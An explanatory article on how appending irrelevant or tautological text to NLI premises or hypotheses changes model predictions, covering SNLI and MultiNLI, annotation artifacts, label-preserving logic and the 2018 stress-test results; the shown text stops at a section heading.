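# Text appending in natural language inference: why added irrelevant text changes a model's answer

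## Natural language inference and what it means to append text

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text supports another. A system takes a premise as given and assigns a hypothesis one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise leaves the question open. Many papers call this task recognizing textual entailment. Researchers have long treated it as a test of language understanding, because doing it well requires handling negation, quantity, reference and the meanings of individual words. Text appending means adding an irrelevant or trivially true statement to the premise or the hypothesis, and it often causes models with high scores on the standard test sets to change a correct answer.

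Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators an example that shows all three labels. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses go with it:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

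The labels follow ordinary judgement more than strict logic. Logically, the field in the premise could be indoors, and the same dogs could be on a couch an hour later. The annotators were told to rely on the premise and their knowledge of the world.

### How SNLI and MultiNLI came about

The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built with about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph, then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones the hypotheses. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, with premises averaging 14.1 tokens (roughly, words) and hypotheses 8.3. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each chose a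 label independently. Counting the original label, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) again had workers write three hypotheses for a single sentence, but they drew the premises from a wider range of sources. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The premises average 22.3 words, and the longest has 401. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so papers often report separate results for "matched" test examples, which come from those five genres, and "mismatched" examples, which come from the rest.

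This way of making data has a side effect that matters when text is appended. The sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe one event, and otherwise the right label is neutral. Bowman and colleagues settled such cases by having both sentences describe the same scene. They noted that, applied consistently, this assumption makes a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about somebody's lunch. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call the assumption reference determinacy in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, and argue that a model trained only on such pairs gets little practice in recognizing irrelevant text.

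The workers also left clues to the label in the hypotheses they wrote. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still found the correct label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are associated with contradiction, because negating the premise is an easy way to write a false sentence. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the label without being the reason for it. Appending text to a hypothesis makes it longer and may add a "not", so it can change the answer of a model that relies on shortcuts, even when the premise supports the hypothesis exactly as well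 as before.

### Irrelevant text in practice

Outside the laboratory, people use NLI models mainly to check claims. In *GauntletScore* (2026), Hobbs and Hinson, whose company builds such a checker, describe comparing a generated sentence with its source document as a standard safeguard for AI-written text. They count entailment models among the earlier tools for doing this. Some current systems still use an NLI model. One method in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, splits an answer into single claims, retrieves five passages for each, and uses an NLI model to compare every passage with the claim. It multiplies the probability of entailment by the passage's relevance score and takes the highest product as the evidence for the claim. Other systems ask a large language model directly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) prompts the model to decide whether a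 document entails a claim, "only using the facts in the document", and to answer YES or NO.

In all of these uses, most of the premise may be irrelevant to the hypothesis. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that the average premise has 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) in SNLI and 28 in MultiNLI. In ContractNLI, a dataset of legal contracts, the average premise has 2,409 tokens in about 80 sentences, while the average hypothesis has 19 tokens. Their model, trained on short pairs, handled premises somewhat longer than those in its training data but did worse on premises above about 400 tokens.

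The usual remedy is to split the document into smaller pieces. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued in *SummaC* that NLI models had done poorly at checking summaries because they were trained on sentences but used on whole documents. They scored pairs of single sentences and combined the scores, which raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries) to 74.4%, five percentage points above earlier work.

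Reducing a premise to the sentence that contains the evidence works only if that sentence makes sense by itself. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports a case in which the source sentence was "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim was that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The NLI model answered neutral because only the preceding sentence explained what "it" was. Adding the surrounding context to the premise often pushed the input past the model's limit of 512 tokens, and the model struggled with claims that drew on several parts of the context. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (2021) instead rewrites the key sentence so that it makes sense without the context.

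Chen and colleagues looked at the extreme case, in which the whole premise may be irrelevant. They paired claims with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand, 905 of them neutral. A model trained on five NLI datasets together correctly labelled 54% of the neutral pairs, and the same model trained on SNLI alone correctly labelled 22%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model that received eight worked examples, correctly labelled 90%, but only 37% of its contradiction labels were correct. Models should do better on ordinary retrieved sentences, because Chen and colleagues drew these pairs from those that another NLI model had marked as entailment or contradiction. The experiment also differs from text appending, which keeps the original evidence and adds text to it.

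### Three choices that define an appended-text test

The idea of appending text came from reading comprehension, where a program answers questions about a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to NLI in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They judged that such distracting sentences could change the correct label of an NLI pair, so they added tautologies (statements true in every possible situation) instead.

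Text appending means adding text to the premise or the hypothesis without changing the original words. Added text that is irrelevant to the correct answer is a distractor. Test designers have to choose what to add, which text to add it to, and where in that text to put it. The table gives one example of each main kind of addition.

| Kind of addition | Example | Text that receives it | Position |
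|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology | "and true is true" | Hypothesis | End |
| True fact | "Lacks energy refers to whether an individual has/had a lack of energy." | Hypothesis | Front |
| Unrelated sentence | Copper conducts electricity. | Premise (two dogs in a field) | End |
| Misleading near-match | "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." | Paragraph, the counterpart of a premise | End |

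The tautology is from Naik and colleagues. The true fact is a medical definition from a clinical test set in *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), where it accompanies a claim about how many days a treatment lasts. The copper sentence is made up as an illustration. Jia and Liang's near-match goes with a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway, and the added sentence has a different quarterback, a different number and a bowl that does not exist.

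Irrelevant text can be more or less closely related to the question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which is about language models in general rather than NLI, tests three kinds of irrelevant sentence placed before a question about a country: one about physics, one about the geography of a different country, and one giving a different fact about the same country. All three lowered the model's score for the correct answer. In the same paper, choosing the most damaging sentence for each example had a larger effect than choosing one at random, so results from tests that search for the worst addition are not comparable with results from tests that use one fixed phrase.

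Jia and Liang considered their choice to add text at the end of the paragraph somewhat arbitrary and thought the beginning was also possible. They avoided the middle because a sentence inserted there can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. "Appended" text does not always come at the end. Jullien and colleagues describe their definitions as appended, but in their printed example the definition comes before the claim.

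Readers most easily overlook which text receives the addition. Many of the best-known appending tests change the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues built three tests from tautologies. Two change the hypothesis, and the third appends "and true is true" to the premise five times. The clinical test set adds all of its definitions to the hypothesis, which Jullien and colleagues call the statement. In document checking, however, the irrelevant text is in the premise.

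Results from appending text to the hypothesis need not hold for appending it to the premise, and a model could fail one kind of test and pass the other. For the label to remain entailment, the premise has to support everything in a longer hypothesis, but much of a longer premise can be irrelevant without changing the label. The clinical definitions are 15 to 20 tokens long, and adding one nearly doubles the length of the average statement. Premises in the same data can have up to 500 tokens, so a definition would add little to the length of the longest ones.

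### The models

Three types of model appear in this research, and an added phrase enters each of them differently.

A sentence encoder turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate fixed-length lists of numbers, and a small classifier uses both lists to pick the label. The simplest version that Williams and colleagues tried adds up the numbers that stand for the individual words. Another runs through the words in order with a recurrent network and averages the network's states. The two versions reached about 65% and 67% accuracy on MultiNLI, respectively. In the first version, the words "and true is true" are added to the sum like any others. Because the model encodes each text separately, their relevance to the other text can't affect the encoding. Naik and colleagues ran their 2018 tests on models of this type.

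A fine-tuned transformer starts as a network such as BERT, RoBERTa or T5, which has been trained on a large amount of general text, and is then trained further on labelled NLI pairs. It takes the premise and hypothesis as a single input and can weigh every word of one against every word of the other. In principle it can learn to give an irrelevant phrase almost no weight, but its design does not guarantee this, so only experiments can show whether it does. Researchers still use such models as baselines. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compares BERT, RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT with large language models from Qwen3.8-27B to Grok 4.7.

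A prompted large language model needs no training on NLI pairs. The user writes an instruction that contains both texts and asks for a label, either with no worked examples (zero-shot) or with a few (few-shot). *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu et al., 2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did rather badly on most NLI test sets without examples and much better with one, and that the gains levelled off at around ten. It tested only base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and those models are now old. However, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that the label of a single worked example still makes a significant difference for most of the models tested, and that examples of entailment work best. A test of added text on a prompted model therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt fixed. Otherwise, a change of answer may come from another change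 in the prompt rather than from the distractor.

A test of appended text also has to compare answers pair by pair. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) says that a large language model's performance on each example should not change substantially when irrelevant context is added. An average can hide many changes, because a correct answer that turns wrong and a wrong answer that turns correct cancel out.

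## When added text should leave the answer unchanged

A changed answer is a mistake only if the correct answer has stayed the same, so every appended-text test needs an argument that its addition is label-preserving, meaning that it does not change the correct label. Naik and colleagues argued that adding "and" plus a tautology, a statement that is always true, does not change when a sentence is true. In symbols, p ∧ True = p, where p is the premise. "Two dogs are running through a field and true is true" therefore entails, contradicts and leaves open the same hypotheses as the sentence without the tautology. The same reasoning applies when the tautology is added to the hypothesis.

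Joining the tautology with "and" also keeps each text to one sentence, as in most NLI data. Naik and colleagues chose tautologies that share no topic words with the pair, and they scored a model f by the share of altered pairs on which its answer matches the original label:

Adv(a) = (1/|D|) Σ 1{f(p, h, a) = c}

Here D is the set of test pairs, h is the hypothesis, a is the tautology and c is the original label. The term in braces is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score makes sense only if the argument above holds, because if adding the tautology changed the correct label of some pairs, a model that answered those pairs correctly would lose points.

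### Adding something that is not a tautology

Most irrelevant sentences, such as "The museum opens at nine", are true in some situations and false in others, unlike tautologies. The effect of such a sentence on the label depends on whether it is added to the premise or the hypothesis, which follows from how the labels are defined. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis is false in all of them. The pair is neutral if the hypothesis is true in some of those situations and false in others.

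Without the reference to possible situations, no pair could be neutral. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, point out that two earlier papers defined entailment with the "if p then h" of classical propositional logic, which is false only when p is true and h is false. Under that definition, a pair is neutral only if "if p then h" and "if p then not h" are both false. But the first is false only if h is false, and the second only if h is true, so they can't both be false.

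The table shows what happens when someone adds a statement q. In every row the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Text that receives q | Original label | Does the label survive? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Entailment | Yes | The premise gains "The museum opens at nine." It still entails "Dogs are running." |
| Premise | Contradiction | Yes | With the same addition, the premise still contradicts "No dogs are running." |
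| Premise | Neutral | Yes, unless p and q together settle h | "The dogs are chasing a rabbit" stays neutral after the museum sentence. If q is "The dogs are chasing a brown rabbit", it becomes entailed. |
| Hypothesis | Entailment | Only if p also entails q | "Dogs are running and the museum opens at nine" is neutral. |
| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Yes | "No dogs are running and the museum opens at nine" is still a contradiction. |
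| Hypothesis | Neutral | Yes, unless p rules out h and q together | "The dogs are chasing a rabbit and the museum opens at nine" stays neutral. If q is "they are lying still", the result is a contradiction. |

Adding text to a premise makes it true in fewer situations. A hypothesis that was true in all of the original situations is still true in those that remain, and one that was false in all of them is still false. Adding text to a hypothesis makes it claim more, so it is harder to support and easier to refute. A tautology meets every condition in the table, because every premise entails it and it rules out no situation.

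The premise rows have one exception, which occurs when q contradicts p. No situation then makes the longer premise true, so under the definitions above it both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. Blanck and colleagues also consider a version of the definitions in which entailment and contradiction require a possible premise, so any pair with an impossible premise is neutral. They think this version fits SNLI better, since each premise there is the caption of a real photograph. They also cite a check of 1,000 pairs from e-SNLI, a version of the corpus with written explanations, which found no premise that contradicted itself. A model trained on such data was not trained on self-contradictory premises, so a distractor should not conflict with the original premise.

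Models trained on SNLI mostly follow the principle behind the first two rows. The longer premise entails the original, so it must also entail whatever the original entails and contradict whatever the original contradicts. Blanck and colleagues tested this principle with a RoBERTa-based model on chains of three sentences, keeping only chains in which the model had labelled both adjacent pairs correctly. When the first sentence entailed the second and the second entailed the third, the model answered that the first entailed the third in 96.8% of 2,975 cases. When the second instead contradicted the third, the model answered that the first also contradicted the third in 98.3% of 3,001 cases. However, the chains used ordinary captions and hypotheses with no irrelevant text attached, so a model could do well on them and still fail when part of the premise is noise.

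Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) also tested the rule for entailed hypotheses directly in *NLI under the Microscope*, according to Blanck and colleagues. They had a language model split hypotheses into smaller claims. If the premise entails the whole hypothesis, it must entail each of those claims. A model with high accuracy on the whole pairs could still give answers on the parts that were inconsistent with its answers on the whole pairs.

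Adding an ordinary irrelevant fact to an entailed hypothesis makes "neutral" the correct answer. In the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, models often gave the same answer when the addition was a tautology, even though the correct answer was still "entailment". A model that has learned to answer "neutral" whenever the hypothesis contains something the premise does not support has learned a good rule, but it wrongly applies that rule to tautologies, which need no support.

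### Are medical definitions safe to add?

The clinical test set adds its definitions to the hypothesis, so the stricter row of the table applies. An entailed statement stays entailed only if the trial report also entails the definition, and the reports do not state the definitions. Jullien and colleagues nevertheless treat the addition as leaving the label unchanged. They reason that the definitions, which come from the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, are universally true and add no information about the particular trial.

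There is a good case that adding a correct definition of a medical term to the hypothesis should leave the answer unchanged. The SNLI instructions already allowed workers to use background knowledge, and Blanck and colleagues suggest that the definition of entailment should consider only situations similar enough to the real world. Medical terms have their usual meanings in all of these situations, so every premise entails a correct definition, just as it entails "true is true". The definition in the printed example is also nearly a tautology, since it explains "lacks energy" as having a lack of energy. Because it is a separate sentence, a reader might well take it as a note on vocabulary and judge only the claim that follows.

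The case against leaving the answer unchanged starts from the organisers' description of the definitions as both universally true and neutral in relation to the premises. As the labels are defined above, both can't hold, because a premise entails anything true in every situation. If a definition is neutral, adding it to an entailed statement makes the whole statement neutral. The clinical task offers only entailment and contradiction, so a strict reader would have no correct label to choose.

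Whether the answer should change also depends on what the system is for. A claim checker that may use only the facts in the document, as the ThinknCheck prompt requires, should not approve a statement containing a definition that the document lacks. A reader who does not know a medical term also cannot confirm its definition from the trial report, even if it is true, and may reasonably hesitate to call the whole statement supported.

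The convention therefore seems sound for definitions that are nearly circular and weaker for those that contain real information. The dispute concerns only statements that were originally entailed. A contradicted statement stays contradicted whatever text is added to it, so a model that changes its answer is clearly wrong. The clinical test's consistency score combines entailed and contradicted statements, and separate scores would show how much of the measured failure depends on the convention.

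### Conclusions that new information can weaken

The table assumes strict entailment, but NLI labels follow a looser standard. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that entailment in formal logic depends only on the form of the sentences, while in NLI it usually also depends on what the words mean. The paper uses the term "entailment by democracy" for cases where the label is whatever most people would infer.

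*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) quotes an influential definition from 2005, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. "Typically" and "most likely" allow exceptions, so an added sentence can undo this looser kind of entailment, though it can never undo strict entailment. In SNLI's example, the premise about two dogs running through a field is paired with "There are animals outdoors", and the label is entailment. If a sentence were added placing the field inside a covered stadium, that label would no longer fit.

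An inference is defeasible if new information can weaken or overturn it. In an example from Rudinger and colleagues, a drinking glass fell. We would expect it to have broken, but much less so if we learned that it landed on a pile of laundry. They define a weakener as an added sentence, consistent with the premise, that makes a person think the hypothesis is less likely, and a strengthener as one that makes it seem more likely.

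To study this, they collected weakeners and strengtheners for three existing datasets, including about 10,000 pairs from SNLI. In one pair, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. "The men are studying a tour map" weakens the hypothesis, and "The dog is a sheep dog" strengthens it. For each pair, five crowd workers each wrote one weakener and one strengthener. They could not contradict the premise or simply negate the hypothesis. Other workers then rated the sentences, and for the SNLI pairs their ratings agreed with the intended direction for 77% of weakeners and 90% of strengtheners.

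RoBERTa, fine-tuned on these examples, told the two kinds apart 81.6% of the time on the SNLI pairs, close to the human figure of 83.6%. Part of this success came from clues in the wording, since a version that saw only the added sentence still reached 65.1%, compared with about 50% for always choosing the more common answer. A version that saw the hypothesis and the added sentence but not the premise reached 79.7%.

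These results are only partly relevant to text appending. Nearly all of the SNLI pairs were neutral to begin with, so the dataset does not show how often a new sentence overturns an entailment label. The workers also wrote every sentence to either strengthen or weaken the hypothesis, and the model only had to choose which. It never had to recognize that a sentence does neither, as a distractor test requires. When Rudinger and colleagues had two language models from 2019 write the sentences instead, about 27% of the generated sentences in a sample from the SNLI pairs neither strengthened nor weakened the hypothesis.

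A more recent benchmark, *DERELAB* (2026), gives a language model information in steps. Some steps overturn an earlier conclusion, while others are irrelevant distractors. An ideal reasoner would revise its conclusion when a step overturns it and keep it when a step is a distractor. The problems consist of artificial rules and classifications. A typical distractor concerns a neighbouring branch of the classification, much like a fact about penguins added to a question about sparrows.

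A model that ignored all added text would pass every distractor test but fail at defeasible inference. It also can't safely ignore only the text that looks unrelated. Srikanth and Rudinger give the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table, from which a reader might infer that they are having a work meeting. The sentence "the people are toddlers" has no words in common with that hypothesis but makes it very unlikely. A model has to know something about toddlers to recognize this, because word overlap won't help.

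### When both texts describe the same scene

Another difficulty is that even a unanimous label can depend on reference determinacy, the assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. Chen and colleagues cite an SNLI pair whose premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and whose hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, but the two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same situation.

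An added sentence can change a label that depends on this assumption. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise about the two dogs because the reader takes the pets to be those dogs. If the premise also mentions two cats sitting on a couch, the pets may be the cats, and the contradiction disappears. In the strict table, the meaning of "the pets" is fixed, so this case doesn't arise.

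Adding text to the hypothesis raises a similar problem. Blanck and colleagues suspect that in SNLI a caption also counts as a fairly complete description of its scene. A reader who assumes this may judge an extra event in the hypothesis to be false, even though the caption doesn't logically rule it out. General facts such as "Copper conducts electricity" are safer distractors than sentences about people and events, because they mention nobody the other text might refer to.

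Chen and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment shows how models trained on data with this assumption built in handle irrelevant premises. The experiment paired claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, with sentences retrieved from pages other than the correct one. A version of RoBERTa preselected the pairs and made some plain mistakes. For example, it answered contradiction when the claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal and the retrieved sentence reported deposits of rare-earth elements without naming the place. Coal is not a rare-earth element, so the sentence is irrelevant wherever the deposits are.

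Chen and colleagues used a fourth label, ambiguous, for pairs in which the answer depends on who or what a word refers to. One claim said that Sabbir Khan directed his first film in 2001, and the retrieved sentence said that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the sentence contradicts the claim. Of the 1,143 pairs, 135 were ambiguous, 66 were contradictions, 37 were entailments and the rest were neutral. Three of the researchers separately labelled 102 of the pairs, and their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

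The model trained on five NLI datasets recognized 54% of the neutral pairs and labelled far too many pairs as contradiction or entailment. It found 92% of the true contradictions and 89% of the true entailments, but only 16% of its contradiction labels and 26% of its entailment labels were correct. The same model recognized 42% of the neutral pairs when trained on MultiNLI alone and 67% when trained on ANLI alone. ANLI is probably the dataset whose annotation relied least on reference determinacy, but Chen and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the cause of the difference.

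They also tried to remove the assumption from the training data. They discarded entailment and contradiction examples in which the premise and hypothesis shared at most 15% of their combined vocabulary, guessing that these labels were the most likely to depend on it. Recognition of neutral pairs rose from 54% to 69%, while the share of true contradictions found fell from 92% to 85%. This is some evidence that the assumption contributes to the problem, but the filter also removes examples that teach a model that texts with few words in common can still be related. The model may have learned to answer neutral when word overlap is low. Because an added tautology lowers the overlap, that shortcut would make the model more vulnerable to one.

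Models also erred in the opposite direction from the stress tests, giving too few neutral answers when the premise was irrelevant, rather than too many when tautologies were added. Reference determinacy may explain why a model treats an irrelevant premise sentence as relevant, but it does not explain why adding "and true is true" makes a model answer neutral.

People do not apply the assumption uniformly either. Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people relabelled each SNLI or MultiNLI example without being told whether to assume that the two texts described the same thing. Nearly half of the pairs had ambiguous references, and the majority label for these was more likely to be neutral. The labels of many ordinary NLI pairs are therefore debatable before anyone adds a distractor.

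### Do people keep the original labels?

Tautologies avoid most of these difficulties because they add no information and mention nobody. But people expect each remark in a conversation to have a purpose, so a reader may wonder why a sentence about a country's history includes "and true is true". Naik and colleagues recognized that this might make the task harder for people too, in which case a fall in a model's accuracy would be less surprising.

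Naik and colleagues had three annotators label pairs from the altered sets. The annotators' labels agreed with the original label 91% of the time on the word overlap test, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and 85% of the time on the length mismatch test, which adds the phrase to the premise five times. They considered this similar to the agreement reported for MultiNLI and concluded that the examples were not too unnatural or difficult. They also checked the grammar of 100 altered examples and found two ungrammatical, both for reasons unrelated to the added phrase.

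The 91% figure shows that the addition does not often change the correct label, since people would otherwise have disagreed with the original labels far more. No model that Naik and colleagues tested exceeded 59% on the same test. It is harder to tell how much the phrase distracts people, because the comparison with MultiNLI involves different annotators. Measuring this would require the same annotators to label the same pairs with and without the phrase. The lower figure for length mismatch is a little surprising, because adding text to the premise is logically the safer change. The cause may be the repeated phrase or the particular pairs the annotators saw.

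The negation test, which adds "and false is not true", has no reported agreement figure. One would be useful because that phrase is harder to understand than "true is true", and people may sometimes misread it.

People can label a sentence correctly while finding it bizarre, so agreement on labels does not show that the sentences are natural. People who see the same phrase attached to many examples also soon learn to skip it. The models could not learn this, because their training data contained no such examples. Naik and colleagues reply that people ignore such distractions naturally, and that a model that understands the sentences should not need practice with a particular phrase. That seems right as a standard for language understanding, but it does not tell us how often the same model would fail on irrelevant text that people actually write. Measuring that would require tests with ordinary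 sentences.

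## Tests that attach a fixed phrase, and what the errors reveal

A stress test applies one known change to many existing examples. Naik and colleagues chose their changes by studying examples that an NLI model had got wrong and grouping the errors by likely cause. Three of their tests, the distraction tests, attach a tautology to every pair in the MultiNLI development set (labelled pairs held back from training) and keep the original label:

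- Word overlap adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Negation adds "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- Length mismatch adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise.

Each test targets a suspected weakness. A model may treat many shared words as a sign of entailment, treat the word "not" as a sign of contradiction, or perform poorly when the premise is much longer than the hypothesis.

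### The 2018 scores

Naik and colleagues tested six sentence encoders. One of them, Nie and Bansal's stack of recurrent networks, had won a 2017 competition on MultiNLI. The gated-attention encoder and RiverCorners give some words more weight than others, and InferSent is a general-purpose encoder. The other two are simple baselines: the word-sum model and the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions. The table gives percent accuracy on the matched pairs.

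| Model | Original pairs | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Word sum | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

On the negation test, the competition winner did little better than the score of about 35% it would have got by always giving the most common label. It was the most accurate model on the original pairs, and its accuracy fell the most on all three tests. Nobody would choose any of the six models today, but later papers still use these scores for comparison.

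A stress test can cause a large drop in accuracy even when the problem it tests is rare in ordinary data. Length mismatch accounted for only 3% of the natural errors that Naik and colleagues sampled from the matched pairs, and 6% of those from the mismatched pairs. The six models got between 26% and 37% of the matched pairs wrong, so 3% of their errors would be about one pair in a hundred. Yet the length mismatch test lowered the Nie and Bansal model's accuracy by 26 points. The test also exaggerates length mismatch, because it lengthens the premise by repeating one phrase five times, while a long premise in ordinary text has real content.

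### Most of the new errors are false neutrals

A model makes a false neutral error when it answers neutral but the correct label is entailment or contradiction. False neutrals made up 38.5% of the BiLSTM's errors on the original pairs, but 83.2% on the word overlap test and 75.9% on the length mismatch test.

The total number of errors also rose, so these shares understate the shift. Multiplying the shares by the error rates shows that false neutrals rose from about 11% of all pairs to about 36% on word overlap and 38% on length mismatch. All other errors together fell from about 18% of pairs to 7% and 12%. The phrase therefore moves the model's answers towards neutral rather than just making them more random, and presumably corrects some earlier mistakes on pairs that really were neutral.

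In the negation test, Naik and colleagues again found more false neutrals, but no increase in false contradictions. This result was less expected, because adding "not" should produce more false contradictions if models treat the word as a sign of contradiction.

They inferred from this pattern that the models rely on word overlap. In the training data, entailed hypotheses tend to reuse words from the premise. A tautology adds words that the other text lacks, which lowers the overlap, so a model that relies on it treats the two texts as less related and answers neutral. On the negation test, the lower overlap would favour neutral and the word "not" would favour contradiction. Since the errors were neutral answers, overlap seemed to be the stronger influence.

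But besides changing the word overlap, the tautology makes the text longer, adds a phrase that is rare in the training data and, when added to the hypothesis, introduces a claim that is not in the premise. Any of these changes could push a model towards neutral.

### Counting the overlap in one pair

One pair in the stress tests has the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent." If we count "country's" as "country", the two texts share four words: "country", "history", "has" and "turbulent". The table shows three measures of their overlap. The last column gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

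| Version of the pair | Hypothesis words also in the premise | Premise words also in the hypothesis | Shared words among all different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| "and true is true" on the hypothesis | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| "and false is not true" on the hypothesis | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
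| "and true is true" five times on the premise | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

Adding the phrase to the hypothesis lowers the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. Adding it to the premise leaves that share at 67% but lowers the share of premise words that also appear in the hypothesis. An explanation based on word overlap therefore has to specify which share the model uses.

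The share of hypothesis words found in the premise is the more plausible cue, because a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise is often entailed. A short hypothesis about a long premise leaves most of the premise's words unmatched whatever the label. But a model that used only this share would be unaffected by the length mismatch test, and all six encoders lost at least 10 points on it. Jaccard similarity falls by the same amount on the word overlap and length mismatch tests, so it could in principle explain both drops. If it does, one repetition of the phrase should do as much harm as five.

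For some of the encoders, the length mismatch result may have a simpler explanation in how they combine words. In this pair, 20 of the 30 words in the longer premise belong to the tautologies, so a model that adds up or averages all the words produces a representation that is largely about "true is true" and only slightly about the country's history. The hypothesis tests have the same effect on a smaller scale, because the tautology makes up 4 words in 10. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) found that a little training on altered pairs closed the gap for word overlap and negation but brought no significant improvement on length mismatch, which also suggests separate causes.

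### Do clues in the training data explain the errors?

The evidence for shortcuts starts with Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which predicted many labels from the hypothesis alone. They also used it to divide the test sets into easy examples, which it labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it didn't. ESIM, a strong recurrent model that compares the two texts word by word, scored 86.2% on the easy matched pairs of MultiNLI and 59.3% on the hard ones. Two other models showed similar gaps. Much of the accuracy of models that see both texts thus comes from examples that don't require reading the premise.

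The clues that Gururangan and colleagues found lead to different predictions about the tautologies.

Negation words predict contradiction, but contradiction did not become a more common answer. The choice of "not" may partly explain this. "Not" is absent from the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in either corpus, while "no" and "nothing" are on the lists. Workers also wrote "not" into hypotheses with other labels, so it is probably a weaker clue than "nobody" or "never".

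In SNLI, longer hypotheses are more likely to be neutral. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Lengthening a hypothesis from six words to ten moves it into the range where neutral is common, which is consistent with the false neutrals the tests produced. However, all six encoders were tested on MultiNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found length to be less informative. Hypothesis length also cannot explain the false neutrals in the length mismatch test, which leaves the hypothesis unchanged.

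Word overlap predicts entailment when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In SNLI, this is true of 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones, and MultiNLI has a similar pattern. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis removes complete overlap in almost any pair. Losing this clue would explain why a model stops answering "entailment", but few entailed hypotheses have complete overlap to begin with.

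In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) ran an experiment that makes it possible to separate clues in the hypothesis from clues that need both texts. They trained one BERT model on the hypothesis alone and another on both texts, then ran the two models on the word overlap and negation tests. They scored each label by F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model finds most of the pairs with that label and is usually right when it gives the label.

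BERT was better at identifying entailment on these tests when it was given only the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only version scored 44.2 on word overlap and 41.2 on negation, while the ordinary version scored 19.2 and 2.4, despite being far more accurate on unaltered pairs (84.5% against 52.5%). If the added length or the word "not" caused the errors by itself, the hypothesis-only version should have been affected at least as much. The ordinary version's drop must therefore depend largely on how it compares the longer hypothesis with the premise.

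### Fine-tuned transformers

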